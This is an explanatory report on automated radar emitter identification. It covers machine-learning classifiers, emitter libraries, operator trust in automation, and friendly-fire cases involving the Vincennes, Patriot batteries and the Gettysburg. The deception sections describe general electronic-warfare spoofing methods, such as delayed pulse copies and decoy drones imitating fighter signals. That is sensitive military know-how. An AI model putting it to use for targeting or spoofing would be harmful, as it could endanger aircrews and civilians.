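|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and measure pulses | Receiver | Microseconds | Whether the receiver is working, and which frequencies it covers |
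| Sort pulses by source | Software | Milliseconds to seconds | Very little, unless she can call up one source's pulses |
| Match to the library | Software | Under a second | Other possible matches, if the display shows them, and the library's date |
| Rank threats | Software, by rules that people wrote | Under a second | Whether the ranking fits the track's speed, height and course |
| Decide | Operator and commander | Seconds to minutes | Other sensors, IFF replies, radio calls and flight plans |
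| Respond | Operator, or the system in automatic mode | Under a second to minutes | Whether to stop an automatic response, if there is time |

### Overlapping and missing pulses

Sorting pulses by transmitter works worst when there are many transmitters, which is also when the operator most needs it. *Blind Source Separation of Radar Signals in Time Domain Using Deep Learning* (2022) says that existing methods can separate pulses under difficult conditions but may fail when signals are weak, come from the same direction or include continuous transmissions. *WVEmbs with its Masking* (2025) says that sorting methods often assume the receiver has detected every pulse, which rarely happens.

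Agnihotri and Kaur tested a machine-learning method that groups radar pulses by transmitter, using simulated recordings with up to 110 transmitters each. The method worked on 256 pulses at a time, from about nine transmitters on average. Its best F1 score was 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect grouping. On simpler simulated signals, it scored 0.80 when 10% of pulses were missing and 0.75 when 30% were.

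The method was also slow. It handled about 15,000 pulses a second, so it would need 11 minutes to process one second of signals arriving at 10 million pulses a second. Nearly 90% of the processing time was spent grouping the pulses after the neural network had processed them, so a faster grouping method could speed it up a lot. A navy would also use specialised hardware and first discard many pulses of no interest.

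Errors in sorting pulses affect every later step. If the software mixes pulses from two radars, the operator sees an ordinary-looking track, but the resulting description may match neither radar, or it may match a third one that isn't there.

Missing pulses seem to affect the recognition of radar types less than the sorting of a dense mixture. In *A Masked Representation Alignment-Based Self-Supervised Learning Method for Radar Emitter Recognition*, recognition accuracy fell only from 99.85% to 98.60% as the share of missing pulses rose from 10% to 50%. In one frequency band, the hardest pair of radars to tell apart was an older type and its improved version. That distinction could be important if the improved radar guides a better missile.

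### Unknown radars and hidden modes

A library can't identify a radar that isn't in it. Courtat and colleagues warn that software may classify a new threat, or an undocumented variation of an old one, poorly or not at all, which can lead to the wrong response. According to *A Detection Method of Novel Class for Radiation Source Individuals*, machine-learning models built for a fixed set of transmitters also often misclassify or miss new ones.

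Some gaps in the recorded data are deliberate, because armed forces don't use certain radar settings, known as wartime reserve modes, in peacetime so that nobody can record them. On the first day of a war, a radar might switch to frequencies or pulse patterns that crews have had no chance to learn. Modern radars also run on software, so their owners can change these settings without building new equipment.

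The operator can look for signs that the label is missing or wrong, such as a strong, unmatched signal from an aircraft flying like a fighter. But an unknown signal might come from a new civil radar or a badly sorted mixture of known signals, so treating every unknown as hostile would be dangerous near an airway. Ignoring unknowns would give an enemy an advantage from hiding a radar mode.

### Deception

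An enemy can also send signals that fit the library. In the simplest deception of a radar, a jammer records a pulse and sends back a copy after a delay. The radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return:

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

An extra 10 microseconds of delay in a radar echo makes an aircraft appear 1.5 kilometres farther away than it is. A cheap drone can also transmit a copy of a fighter's radar signal to deceive a receiver that identifies radars. The copy matches the fighter's entry in the receiver's library of known signals, so the software may report a fighter.

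Operators can best check a machine's identification against a different kind of evidence that the enemy has not also falsified. If the machine identifies an aircraft as a fighter but it is flying at 150 kilometres an hour, it is probably something else. Checking with a second program that uses the same receiver is much less useful, because both programs get the same false pulses.

Deception can succeed even if nobody believes it, because operators spend time dismissing false signals. If 100 decoys each take an operator 20 seconds to dismiss, they use up 33 minutes. Hayhurst and colleagues quote Chinese strategists as wanting to "hide the real and inject the false". Doing both would leave an operator who is busy dismissing false signals with less time to search for the hidden ones.

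### Updating the library

To update a library, an aircraft, ship or ground station first records the new signal. Analysts measure it, link it to a particular radar and add it to a national database. Engineers then convert the entry for each type of receiver, testers check the new version, and crews load it before a mission.

The conversion is difficult because, as Courtat and colleagues explain, a receiver's library holds signatures specific to that receiver, while a national database describes the same radar differently. Existing tools for translating from the national database don't cover everything.

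Hayhurst and colleagues report that the US process for reprogramming electronic-warfare equipment could take months. That was tolerable when radars changed slowly. But if an enemy changes a radar's settings every month and each update takes three months, the library will always be about three versions behind. The operator's experience with the old version is then a poor guide to how far she should trust the new labels.

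Rushing the update is also risky. If engineers give a new entry too wide a frequency range, the entry may match radars that the old library identified correctly. Every ship that loads the update would then misidentify those radars.

Operators on a mission can partly compensate for weak automation, but often not quickly enough. Air University's *Implementing ML & AI for Automatic ELINT Identification*, a short research proposal based on US reconnaissance flights, reports that automated equipment has trouble telling radars on land from radars in the air. Operators are more accurate but slower, and can eventually tell a surface-to-air missile site or a ship from an enemy fighter. The proposal predicts that this delay would cause heavy losses in a war, but it gives no error rates or times to show how large the problem is.

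### What machine learning adds

Machine learning can find patterns that engineers did not describe in advance, and a model can use the whole received signal instead of five measurements per pulse. In *Identification of Radar Signals from the Spectrogram with Open-Set Deep Learning*, Scholl (2025) trained a model on spectrograms, which plot the energy at each frequency over time. The model identified 50 radar emitters with 97% accuracy. Because it doesn't need separate pulses, it also suits radars that transmit continuously, which conventional sorting handles badly.

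Models can also be trained to distinguish individual transmitters of the same design by tiny differences in their electronics. A crew could use this to link a radar to a particular ship. *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) recorded pulses from 12 software-controlled radios. Its best model had an F1 score above 0.98 when the signal was about 300 times as powerful as the noise, but performed close to chance when signal and noise were equally strong.

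That result comes from training and testing within one recording session. White and colleagues also recorded the same transmitters the next day and at different operating temperatures, so other researchers can test whether the differences last. If they don't, the model may be identifying the recording conditions rather than the transmitter, much as an X-ray model can learn to identify the hospital.

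Armed forces are still mostly testing electronic-warfare systems that learn and adapt. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025) reported in December 2025 that some were in trials but none was yet in full operational use. One US Air Force project aims to group millions of pulses and pick out signals that are not in the libraries.

### Recognising unknown radars

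An ordinary classifier always chooses one of the radars it was trained to recognize, even if the signal comes from something else. An "open-set" classifier can also label a signal "unknown". Its developers set a threshold for how closely a signal must resemble a known radar. A stricter threshold catches more unknown radars but also mislabels more known ones as "unknown".

In *Semi-Global Attention and Inter-Class Multi-constraint Enforced Open-Set Radar Emitter Individual Identification*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that identifies known radars by their signals and rejects signals from unknown ones. They used signals from three radars at four frequencies, training the classifier on two of the radars and treating the third as unknown. On average, it correctly identified 91.8% of signals from the known radars and rejected 87.6% of those from the unknown one.

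In a separate test, all three radars were known, but Xu and colleagues trained the model at only one frequency, 15,920 MHz. The last column of the table gives its accuracy at each of the four:

| Frequency tested (MHz) | Known radars identified | Unknown radar rejected | Accuracy after training only at 15,920 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,800 | 89.8% | 95.4% | 65.1% |
| 15,920 | 89.8% | 84.9% | 98.6% |
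| 16,220 | 93.8% | 76.9% | 90.4% |
| 16,340 | 93.7% | 93.4% | 68.2% |

When the frequency changed by less than 1%, from 15,920 to 15,800 MHz, the model's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 65.1%. Guessing among the three radars would give 33%. The larger change to 16,220 MHz reduced accuracy much less. Xu and colleagues attribute this to frequency deviations in the data, which were similar at 15,920 and 16,220 MHz but different at the other frequencies. An operator could not have predicted from the radar's frequency alone when to distrust the model.

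The 87.6% may also overstate how well the model would detect other unknown radars. The unknown radar sent pulses of 8.7 microseconds and both known ones sent pulses of 9.8, so the difference in pulse length may have made the unknown radar easier to detect. If 20 of every 1,000 signals came from unknown radars, a classifier with these average rates would catch about 18 of them but also reject or misidentify about 80 signals from known radars, and someone would have to examine the rejected signals.

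Related studies report a similar range of results. *Energy-based jamming pattern open set recognition via spiking wavelet transformer* reports average accuracies of about 99.5% for known types of jamming, when the jamming was not too weak, and 96.4% for unknown types. In *Open-set specific emitter identification based on CNN-FAN*, Wen, Xie and Liu (2026) worked with Wi-Fi devices, and accuracy fell from 95% to 84% as the share of unknown devices in the test grew. Neither result is a substitute for a test on military radars.

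A classifier can also decline to answer when it is unsure. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, report that this improved recall by up to 46% on very noisy synthetic radar pulses. Here recall means the share of answered cases that the model got right, so it can rise while the model answers fewer cases. The number of declined cases also matters, because the operator has to deal with them.

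In these tests of unknown signals, the researchers chose the unknowns, usually by leaving out part of a dataset. An enemy might instead design a hidden mode to resemble a civil radar, which would defeat a classifier that looks for unfamiliar signals.

### Simulated and recorded signals

Researchers often use simulated signals because, as Agnihotri and Kaur explain, security rules prevent the publication of real military recordings. They then know exactly which transmitter sent each pulse, but the simulation leaves out any fault or interference the designers did not think to include.

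Recorded datasets are starting to appear. In *RadarML*, White, Hosford and Ritchie (2026) released around two million radar waveforms that they had transmitted and received over the air. Researchers can now compare methods on signals that passed through real equipment, although the waveforms are common ones sent from laboratory equipment, not by an enemy trying to hide.

In *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence*, Al-Jarrah and Alsusa (2026) first trained a model on a dataset that included simulated radar signals, then trained it further on signals they measured with their own receiver. The extra training suggests they did not expect simulation alone to be enough, but it doesn't show how much the measured signals improved the model's accuracy.

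Comparing scores across these papers can't show the size of the gap either, because the papers use different transmitters and tasks. A proper test would train one model only on simulated signals, then compare its accuracy on simulated and recorded signals from the same radars. Xu and colleagues' frequency test suggests the loss could be large, since one small change in conditions reduced their model's accuracy by about a third.

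### Learning during a mission

A model that stays fixed during a mission gives the same answer to the same signal, so testers can measure its errors beforehand and crews on different ships can compare their experience of it. But it can't learn a mode that an enemy reveals an hour after take-off. A model that learns during the mission might learn it, but the operator then has to judge a machine whose behaviour is changing.

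Haigh argues that electronic-warfare systems need to learn from very few examples because surprises are normal, and an enemy using a rare radar mode may kill the crew before the system has received that mode several times. Large neural networks can't learn reliably from a single example in the middle of a mission. Haigh therefore suggests training a large network in advance, keeping it fixed, and attaching a small model that can learn quickly. The large network extracts useful features from the signal, and only the small model has to learn which features belong to the new radar.

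A network trained on new groups of pulses can forget earlier ones. To prevent this, Rabie and colleagues reserve part of the network for each group and leave that part unchanged when the model learns the next group. Later groups can still use what the network learned before, but each new group uses up some of the network's capacity.

Courtat and colleagues propose a slower arrangement, in which the system collects and groups unknown signals during a mission and operators confirm or correct the new groups before the next mission. Engineers can then retrain only a small part of the model, possibly even during a mission. Thales already makes a similar tool for communications signals. It marks an unregistered signal as unknown, suggests similar signals and leaves the decision to the operator.

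The white paper calls this tool trustworthy and inherently protected against external attacks. Thales has an interest in saying so. The claim seems too strong, because a tool that compares signatures can still accept a good imitation. Having operators approve new entries reduces the risk that an enemy gets false ones into the system, but only if the operators have the time and evidence to spot them.

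Haigh argues that testers should validate how the system learns, because the model they approve will have changed by the end of the mission. Besides accuracy, the lecture's goals include how much data a system needs, how fast it learns, how it handles surprises and whether it can judge its own confidence. Testers could, for example, present new radars in different orders, mix in false signals, and check whether the system still recognises the old radars.

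Haigh gives no threshold for acceptable performance, so a navy would have to decide how many wrong labels it can accept while a system learns. It would also need a way to tell crews what has changed. Otherwise the systems on two ships could learn from different signals and label the same aircraft differently, and neither crew would know why.

### Simulated submarine operators

Laboratory studies of submarine track management resemble the operator's daily work more than studies of pulses do. In these simulations, participants watch a display of nearby vessels, classify each one, mark when it comes closest to their submarine and decide when to dive. Researchers can automate part of this work and then remove the automation or make it fail.

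Chen, Visser and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management*, ran three experiments with automation that gathered and analysed information but left the decisions to people. They compared several ways of switching it on:

| Arrangement | Performance | Workload | Awareness of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
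| Always on | Better | Lower | Worse |
| Switched on and off by the participant | Moderately better | Lower | Worse |
| Switched on and off according to how busy the task was | No clear change | No clear change | Worse |

When participants returned to manual work after using automation, they did not perform significantly worse than people who had worked manually throughout. But all three kinds of automation made participants worse than that manual group at an unautomated task that required similar information. An aid that classifies tracks for a radar operator may therefore make her worse at predicting where they are going, because she no longer has to study them closely.

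Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues (2022) tested more extensive automation in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* One version recommended classifications and another made them automatically. Both lowered workload, but the recommendations made people worse at the tasks they still did manually. Automatic classification did not, perhaps because nobody had to spend time reading and approving recommendations.

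Late in the session, the automation began misclassifying vessels. People whose system acted automatically were less likely to notice than people who received recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified vessels less accurately than people who had never had automation. Yet the automatic version did not measurably reduce awareness or the ability to return to manual work.

These results only partly fit the 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which linked more automation to worse performance after a failure. In the submarine task, people coped fairly well when they knew they had to take over. They had more trouble with silent errors, the kind that deception would cause. A navy that tests its crews only by switching the aid off could easily miss this weakness.

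The participants were novices who used the simulator briefly. Experienced crews might be better at noticing a wrong classification, or worse if the automation had been right for months. The vessels were not trying to deceive anyone, so the studies can't show how well people detect an enemy's false signals.

### Rating the data before a mission

If operators can't check the data during a mission, someone could check them beforehand. Hayhurst and colleagues propose that commanders rate the data behind uncrewed "robotic wingmen", aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones, before sending them on a mission. Their example is an aircraft that uses AI to detect, classify and jam signals. A commander would rate seven criteria as high, medium or low risk:

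| Criterion | What Hayhurst and colleagues associate with the lowest risk |
|---|---|
| Security | Encryption designed to resist quantum computers |
| Trust | Labels that record what the data are and where they came from |
| Architecture | Data in a common format on the Air Force's shared network |
| Understanding | Electronic-warfare experts close to the aircraft, who can check and update its algorithms |
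| Accessibility | Access for commanders at every level and the specialists who support them |
| Visibility | A direct connection between the operator's brain and the aircraft |
| Interoperability | Common standards across the armed services and allies |

Rating data separately from equipment is sensible because an aircraft can have working engines and an outdated emitter library, and a maintenance report would cover only the engines. The criteria would also cover some failures described earlier. For example, shared standards could have helped with the school in Minab, where a correction was stored in a system unconnected to the main target database.

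However, most of the criteria concern how people store, protect and share data, not whether the data are right. A library could be encrypted, carefully labelled and available to every commander, yet lack an entry for the radar that the aircraft is about to encounter. Data understanding comes closest to addressing this problem, because Hayhurst and colleagues want the aircraft to detect false inputs. They acknowledge that an enemy could design false inputs to get past standard tests for deception.

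The visibility rating is also hard to use. Hayhurst and colleagues reasonably note that a tablet can show only so much data, but connecting the operator's brain to the aircraft is still at the research stage. A commander deciding whether to launch tomorrow would learn more from the library's age, its error rate on recent signals and a list of known gaps.

Nobody has tested the seven criteria. The most useful test would be to give commanders aircraft data with known faults and see whether those who use the ratings make better decisions about when to launch than those who don't. It should include data that are well organised but wrong, since the ratings might make commanders too confident in that case.

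### Machine plans and human plans in DASH 3

The US Air Force has compared machines with people at a later stage of the work, when the crew has a picture of the situation and must decide what to do. In 2025 it held DASH 3, the third in a series of experiments on human-machine teaming, in Las Vegas. Six company teams and one Air Force team brought software that proposed courses of action, such as how a bomber might reach a target or how to manage the electromagnetic spectrum in a battle. American, Canadian and British operators worked with the software.

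DVIDS, the US military's media service, published these results:

| | Time to produce options | Options that were viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Best machine tools | Under one minute | 97% |
| People working with the tools | No figure | No figure |

The first two rows show that a good tool can produce plans much faster than people, and apparently better ones. But the comparison sets the best software against typical human performance, which makes the difference look larger than a comparison of averages would. (The account also gives the time saved as up to 90%, although going from 19 minutes to less than one would save about 95%.)

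The missing figures in the last row would show whether the operators and tools worked well together. If the best tool alone was right 97% of the time, operators who changed its plans could have made them worse. They could also have caught its mistakes in the other 3%, which might include the most dangerous ones. A plan that is viable in a simulation can still fail if it rests on a wrong label, and the exercise did not fully simulate the weather either. Organisers manually introduced problems such as closed airfields.

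One participant, an initially sceptical US lieutenant, described some of the tools' plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, and said this increased her trust. The organisers reported that trust rose steadily during the exercise and that they observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI output). Rising trust is reasonable if the tools kept giving good plans, but it would be calibrated only if operators also trusted the bad plans less. To check this, the Air Force would have to record which plans the operators accepted, changed or rejected, and score the plans before and after their changes.

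## Why have air-defence crews fired on friendly or civilian aircraft?

Crews have fired on friendly or civilian aircraft when the person who could order the shot received a wrong identification and nobody checked it against better evidence in time. Wrong identifications have come from both machines and people. In 2003, a Patriot missile battery's software classified a British jet as an incoming missile. On the USS *Vincennes* in 1988, crew members reported a diving attacker while their consoles showed the aircraft climbing. On the USS *Gettysburg* in 2024, the crew did not know that the equipment for recognising friendly jets was failing.

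### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes after its radar detected the airliner, the *Vincennes* shot it down with a missile, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

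The ship's combat system, Aegis, kept a recording that Fogarty's team could compare with what the crew reported:

| | Recorded at missile launch | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |

Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The crew associated code 1100 with Iranian F-14 fighters.

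The Mode II code probably came from another aircraft. The sailor who supervised identification selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas. His IFF readout did not automatically follow the aircraft he selected, so for almost 90 seconds it still covered the area around the airport. Atmospheric conditions carried radio signals unusually far that day, and Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code.

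Aegis never attached the code to the airliner's track. But the supervisor announced a possible F-14, and a colleague then tagged the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type.

The altitudes that reached the captain, Will Rogers, were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the petty officer who passed on track data began to report, eventually shouting, that it was descending, although his console showed it climbing. The air-warfare officer beside the captain repeated the reports without looking at his own console, which would also have shown the aircraft climbing. He later said that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

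Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to decide whether to fire after learning of the possible threat, and the gunboats and a jammed gun took up much of his attention. When an officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off, partly because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 nautical miles away, two operators identified the aircraft as a pilgrim flight, and the captain judged that it was no threat. The captain's decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

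Too much trust in the machine only partly explains this accident. The Vincennes crew relied too much on one IFF reading, but then they relied on each other and neglected what Aegis was showing them. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data in the ship's command system.

### The dispute over the false descent

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the petty officer's error was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Fogarty also offered simpler explanations. The petty officer might have read out the range, which really was falling, and others might have mistaken it for altitude, or he might have confused the two figures on his console.

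A change of track number may also have confused the crew. According to the inquiry's timeline, the airliner was first assigned the number 4474, which later changed to 4131. About two minutes before the missile hit, an operator briefly called up 4474, which by then belonged to a different aircraft 110 nautical miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew reported. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have read out the wrong aircraft's data by using the old number.

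The display made any such error harder to catch. The large screens showed each track's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, people had to compare successive altitude readings on their own consoles. Fogarty and Crowe both recommended changing this. A better display might not have helped the petty officer, who already had the right number in front of him, but it could have let the captain notice the contradiction.

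The Black Vault describes a 1992 thesis that attributes the accident to organisational factors rather than stress, and the inquiry contains evidence for this explanation too. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, leaving an inexperienced officer in the post whose holder would normally have checked the reports. The officer beside Rogers also had to talk to other ships by radio. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the rearrangement had removed a double check.

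Crist and Crowe disagreed about whether the false reports of a descent changed the outcome. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crowe replied that a climbing aircraft could still have attacked, and that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Crowe's first point is right, but Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, so a correct report could at least have given Rogers a reason to hesitate.

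### Patriot batteries, 2003

Software played a larger part in the loss of a British Tornado jet on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war. A US Army crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles with a Patriot battery, a ground-based missile system. As the Tornado descended towards its base, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen.

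The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The software identified missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, and its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's descent met those criteria. The inquiry board thought that they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

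The Tornado did not reply to the battery's encrypted IFF query. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the aircrew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still coming from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

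A person decided to fire, but the crew had almost no way to check the software's classification of the Tornado as a missile. The software used a missing IFF reply as one of the signs of a missile, so the missing reply could not independently confirm the classification. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

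Another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Fox News reported a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined all three. It found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems often failed to share information. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not Iraq, where there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

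John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the incidents for the US Army, put more emphasis on the people supervising the system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that the Army had automated Patriot without giving enough thought to the job this left for its crews, and had not trained them well enough to do it. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse of automation. If Hawley is right, giving operators a veto would achieve little unless they had the skill and information to know when to use it.

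### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* was coordinating air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The carrier's group had spent hours defending itself against missiles and drones from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The cruiser then fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

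The *Gettysburg*'s crew had taken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, which found problems with nearly every system that could have corrected them:

- The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the crew fired.
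- The early-warning aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.
- Link 16, a data link that aircraft use to send their position and identity automatically, had failed repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.
- The IFF display sometimes showed out-of-date replies, left out encrypted ones or failed to match them with other tracking data.

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account in which the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. Yet the people on watch did not know that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system wasn't working. According to Air Force Times, observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly".

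Poor communication contributed to this. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The plan for the carrier's aircraft did not reach every unit. When commanders ordered jets returning from the strikes to intercept drones, the *Gettysburg*'s captain was surprised and called his superiors to object.

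Some people had evidence that the jets were friendly. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described this evidence in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy released its investigation. He wrote that one operator received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, but someone misidentified the jet when the radar found it again. By his account, another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier also said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough to stop the shot. Eyer relied on unnamed people, so these details are less certain than the investigation's findings.

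A legal officer elsewhere in the carrier group noticed that the supposed missile had the markings of a friendly track. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer monitoring the battle for the group's commander still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Time pressure doesn't explain that delay, though it may explain the first shot.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little training together, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means crew members speak up, and persist, when they think a decision is wrong. This public summary doesn't mention the equipment, although Navy officers told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too. Anyone who read only the summary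 would think the crew had ignored a working system.

### Comparing the causes

| | *Vincennes* | Patriot and the Tornado | *Gettysburg* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | On one IFF reading and on colleagues' reports | On the software's missile label | On IFF and Link 16, which the crew assumed were working |
| Under-reliance | On the altitude and civil code that Aegis showed | No clear sign | On the friendly IFF reply, if Eyer is right |
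| Bad data | A military code, probably from another aircraft | Broad criteria, a failed IFF on the jet, a missing code | Failing IFF and data link, reduced radar coverage |
| Poor handover | An officer passed on altitude reports without checking them | The battery had weak contact with headquarters | The cruiser lacked the carrier's flight plans |
| Time pressure | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | About one minute | Hours of attacks, but also five minutes without a cease-fire order |

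Over-reliance appears in every column, but the crews relied on different things. Telling people to be more sceptical of the machine might have helped the Patriot crew. On the *Vincennes* it could have made things worse, because the crew got the altitude wrong even though the machine's reading was correct.

All three crews also had to interpret silence. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, the Tornado did not answer IFF, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew saw nothing that marked the jets as friendly. Silence is strong evidence of an enemy only if a friendly or civilian aircraft would almost certainly have replied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten friendly tracks for every hostile one and that hostile tracks never reply. If 98% of friendly aircraft reply, a silent track has an 83% chance of being hostile. If faults reduce that share to 50%, the chance falls to 17%, but a crew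 who don't know about the faults will still act as if it were 83%.

Fogarty thought the Airbus pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the international distress frequency. The ship's warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

### Limits of learning from accidents

Investigators know the outcome, so they can spot the decisive clue more easily than the crew could at the time. They also have to choose which information to judge the captain on. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used. The *Gettysburg* investigators judged their captain's decision against all the information available to him and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". By their standard, Rogers might have been judged more harshly, because a nearby console showed the aircraft's correct altitude.

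Hindsight also affects witnesses. One member of the *Vincennes* crew remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six nautical miles away. Fogarty matched this to the airliner's altitude as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. Without the recording, that memory would have looked like good evidence of an attack.

Accident reports also leave out most of the occasions when crews made the right decision. In Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. If they fired at nothing else, 18% of their targets were friendly. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, however, so Patriot crews shot down only about one aircraft per 20,500 flights. Neither figure shows how often an operator overruled a wrong classification.

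The Persian Gulf records have a similar gap. According to U.S. Department of Defense figures, American ships there challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the airliner was shot down. Iranian military aircraft accounted for 125 of those challenges and airliners for two. An officer who learned from these encounters would expect a challenged aircraft to be military. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in one week that July. Nobody recorded how many of them a crew had briefly suspected and then correctly ignored.

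Faults that appear in an accident may also be common on uneventful days. If the *Gettysburg*'s identification systems broke down 11 times a day, they must have failed many times without anyone firing on a friendly jet. To find out which faults matter most, the Navy would have to compare the night of the accident with similar nights when the crew held fire. The third F/A-18, which the *Gettysburg* targeted but did not fire on, would be a good first case to compare.

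Learning from one kind of accident can make the opposite kind more likely. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the crew never fired back. The United States then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the *Stark* attack among the influences on Rogers' decision to fire a year later. In signal detection terms, a miss had led the Navy to lower its threshold for firing, at the risk of more false alarms.

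Too little is known so far about some incidents to say whether automation was to blame. In early March 2026, US Central Command said that three American F-15E fighters had gone down over Kuwait in "an apparent friendly fire incident". All six crew members ejected safely. NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*, published that day, gave no details of how it happened.

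## Which measures bring trust closer to reliability?

The measures that work best give people evidence about the case in front of them, such as the aid's current confidence level, the age of its data or whether its last answer was right. Many others only make people more or less willing to accept the aid's answers in general, so they reduce one kind of error but increase another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid labels 100 tracks and gets 80 right. The radar operator accepts or rejects each label:

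| | Right labels accepted, of 80 | Wrong labels accepted, of 20 | Labels handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 72 | 12 | 80 |
| A general warning to be careful | 60 | 7 | 73 |
| Better evidence about each label | 72 | 6 | 86 |

After the warning, she accepts fewer wrong labels but also rejects 12 more correct ones. Her ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones (d′) stays at about 1. With better evidence, it rises to about 1.8.

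The warning is still worth giving if accepting a wrong label does more than 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is easy to believe when the label is "hostile". But it would be the wrong measure for an operator who already ignores too many alerts, and a commander who sees only her trust ratings can't tell whether she does.

### Showing how reliable the aid is

The simplest measure is to tell people how often the aid is right. In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this with 24 people in a simulated combat identification task. The aid's output was either "friend" or "unknown", and "unknown" could mean an enemy or a friend the aid had failed to recognise. Half of the participants were told how reliable the aid was, and they adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others did as its reliability changed.

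That is a useful change in the threshold for firing, because soldiers should be slower to fire when the aid's "unknown" is less reliable, but it doesn't help them tell which "unknown" is a friend. Participants' reliance on the aid correlated with their trust in it, but not with their beliefs about its reliability. Giving people a reliability percentage in a briefing may therefore change their beliefs without changing their behavior much.

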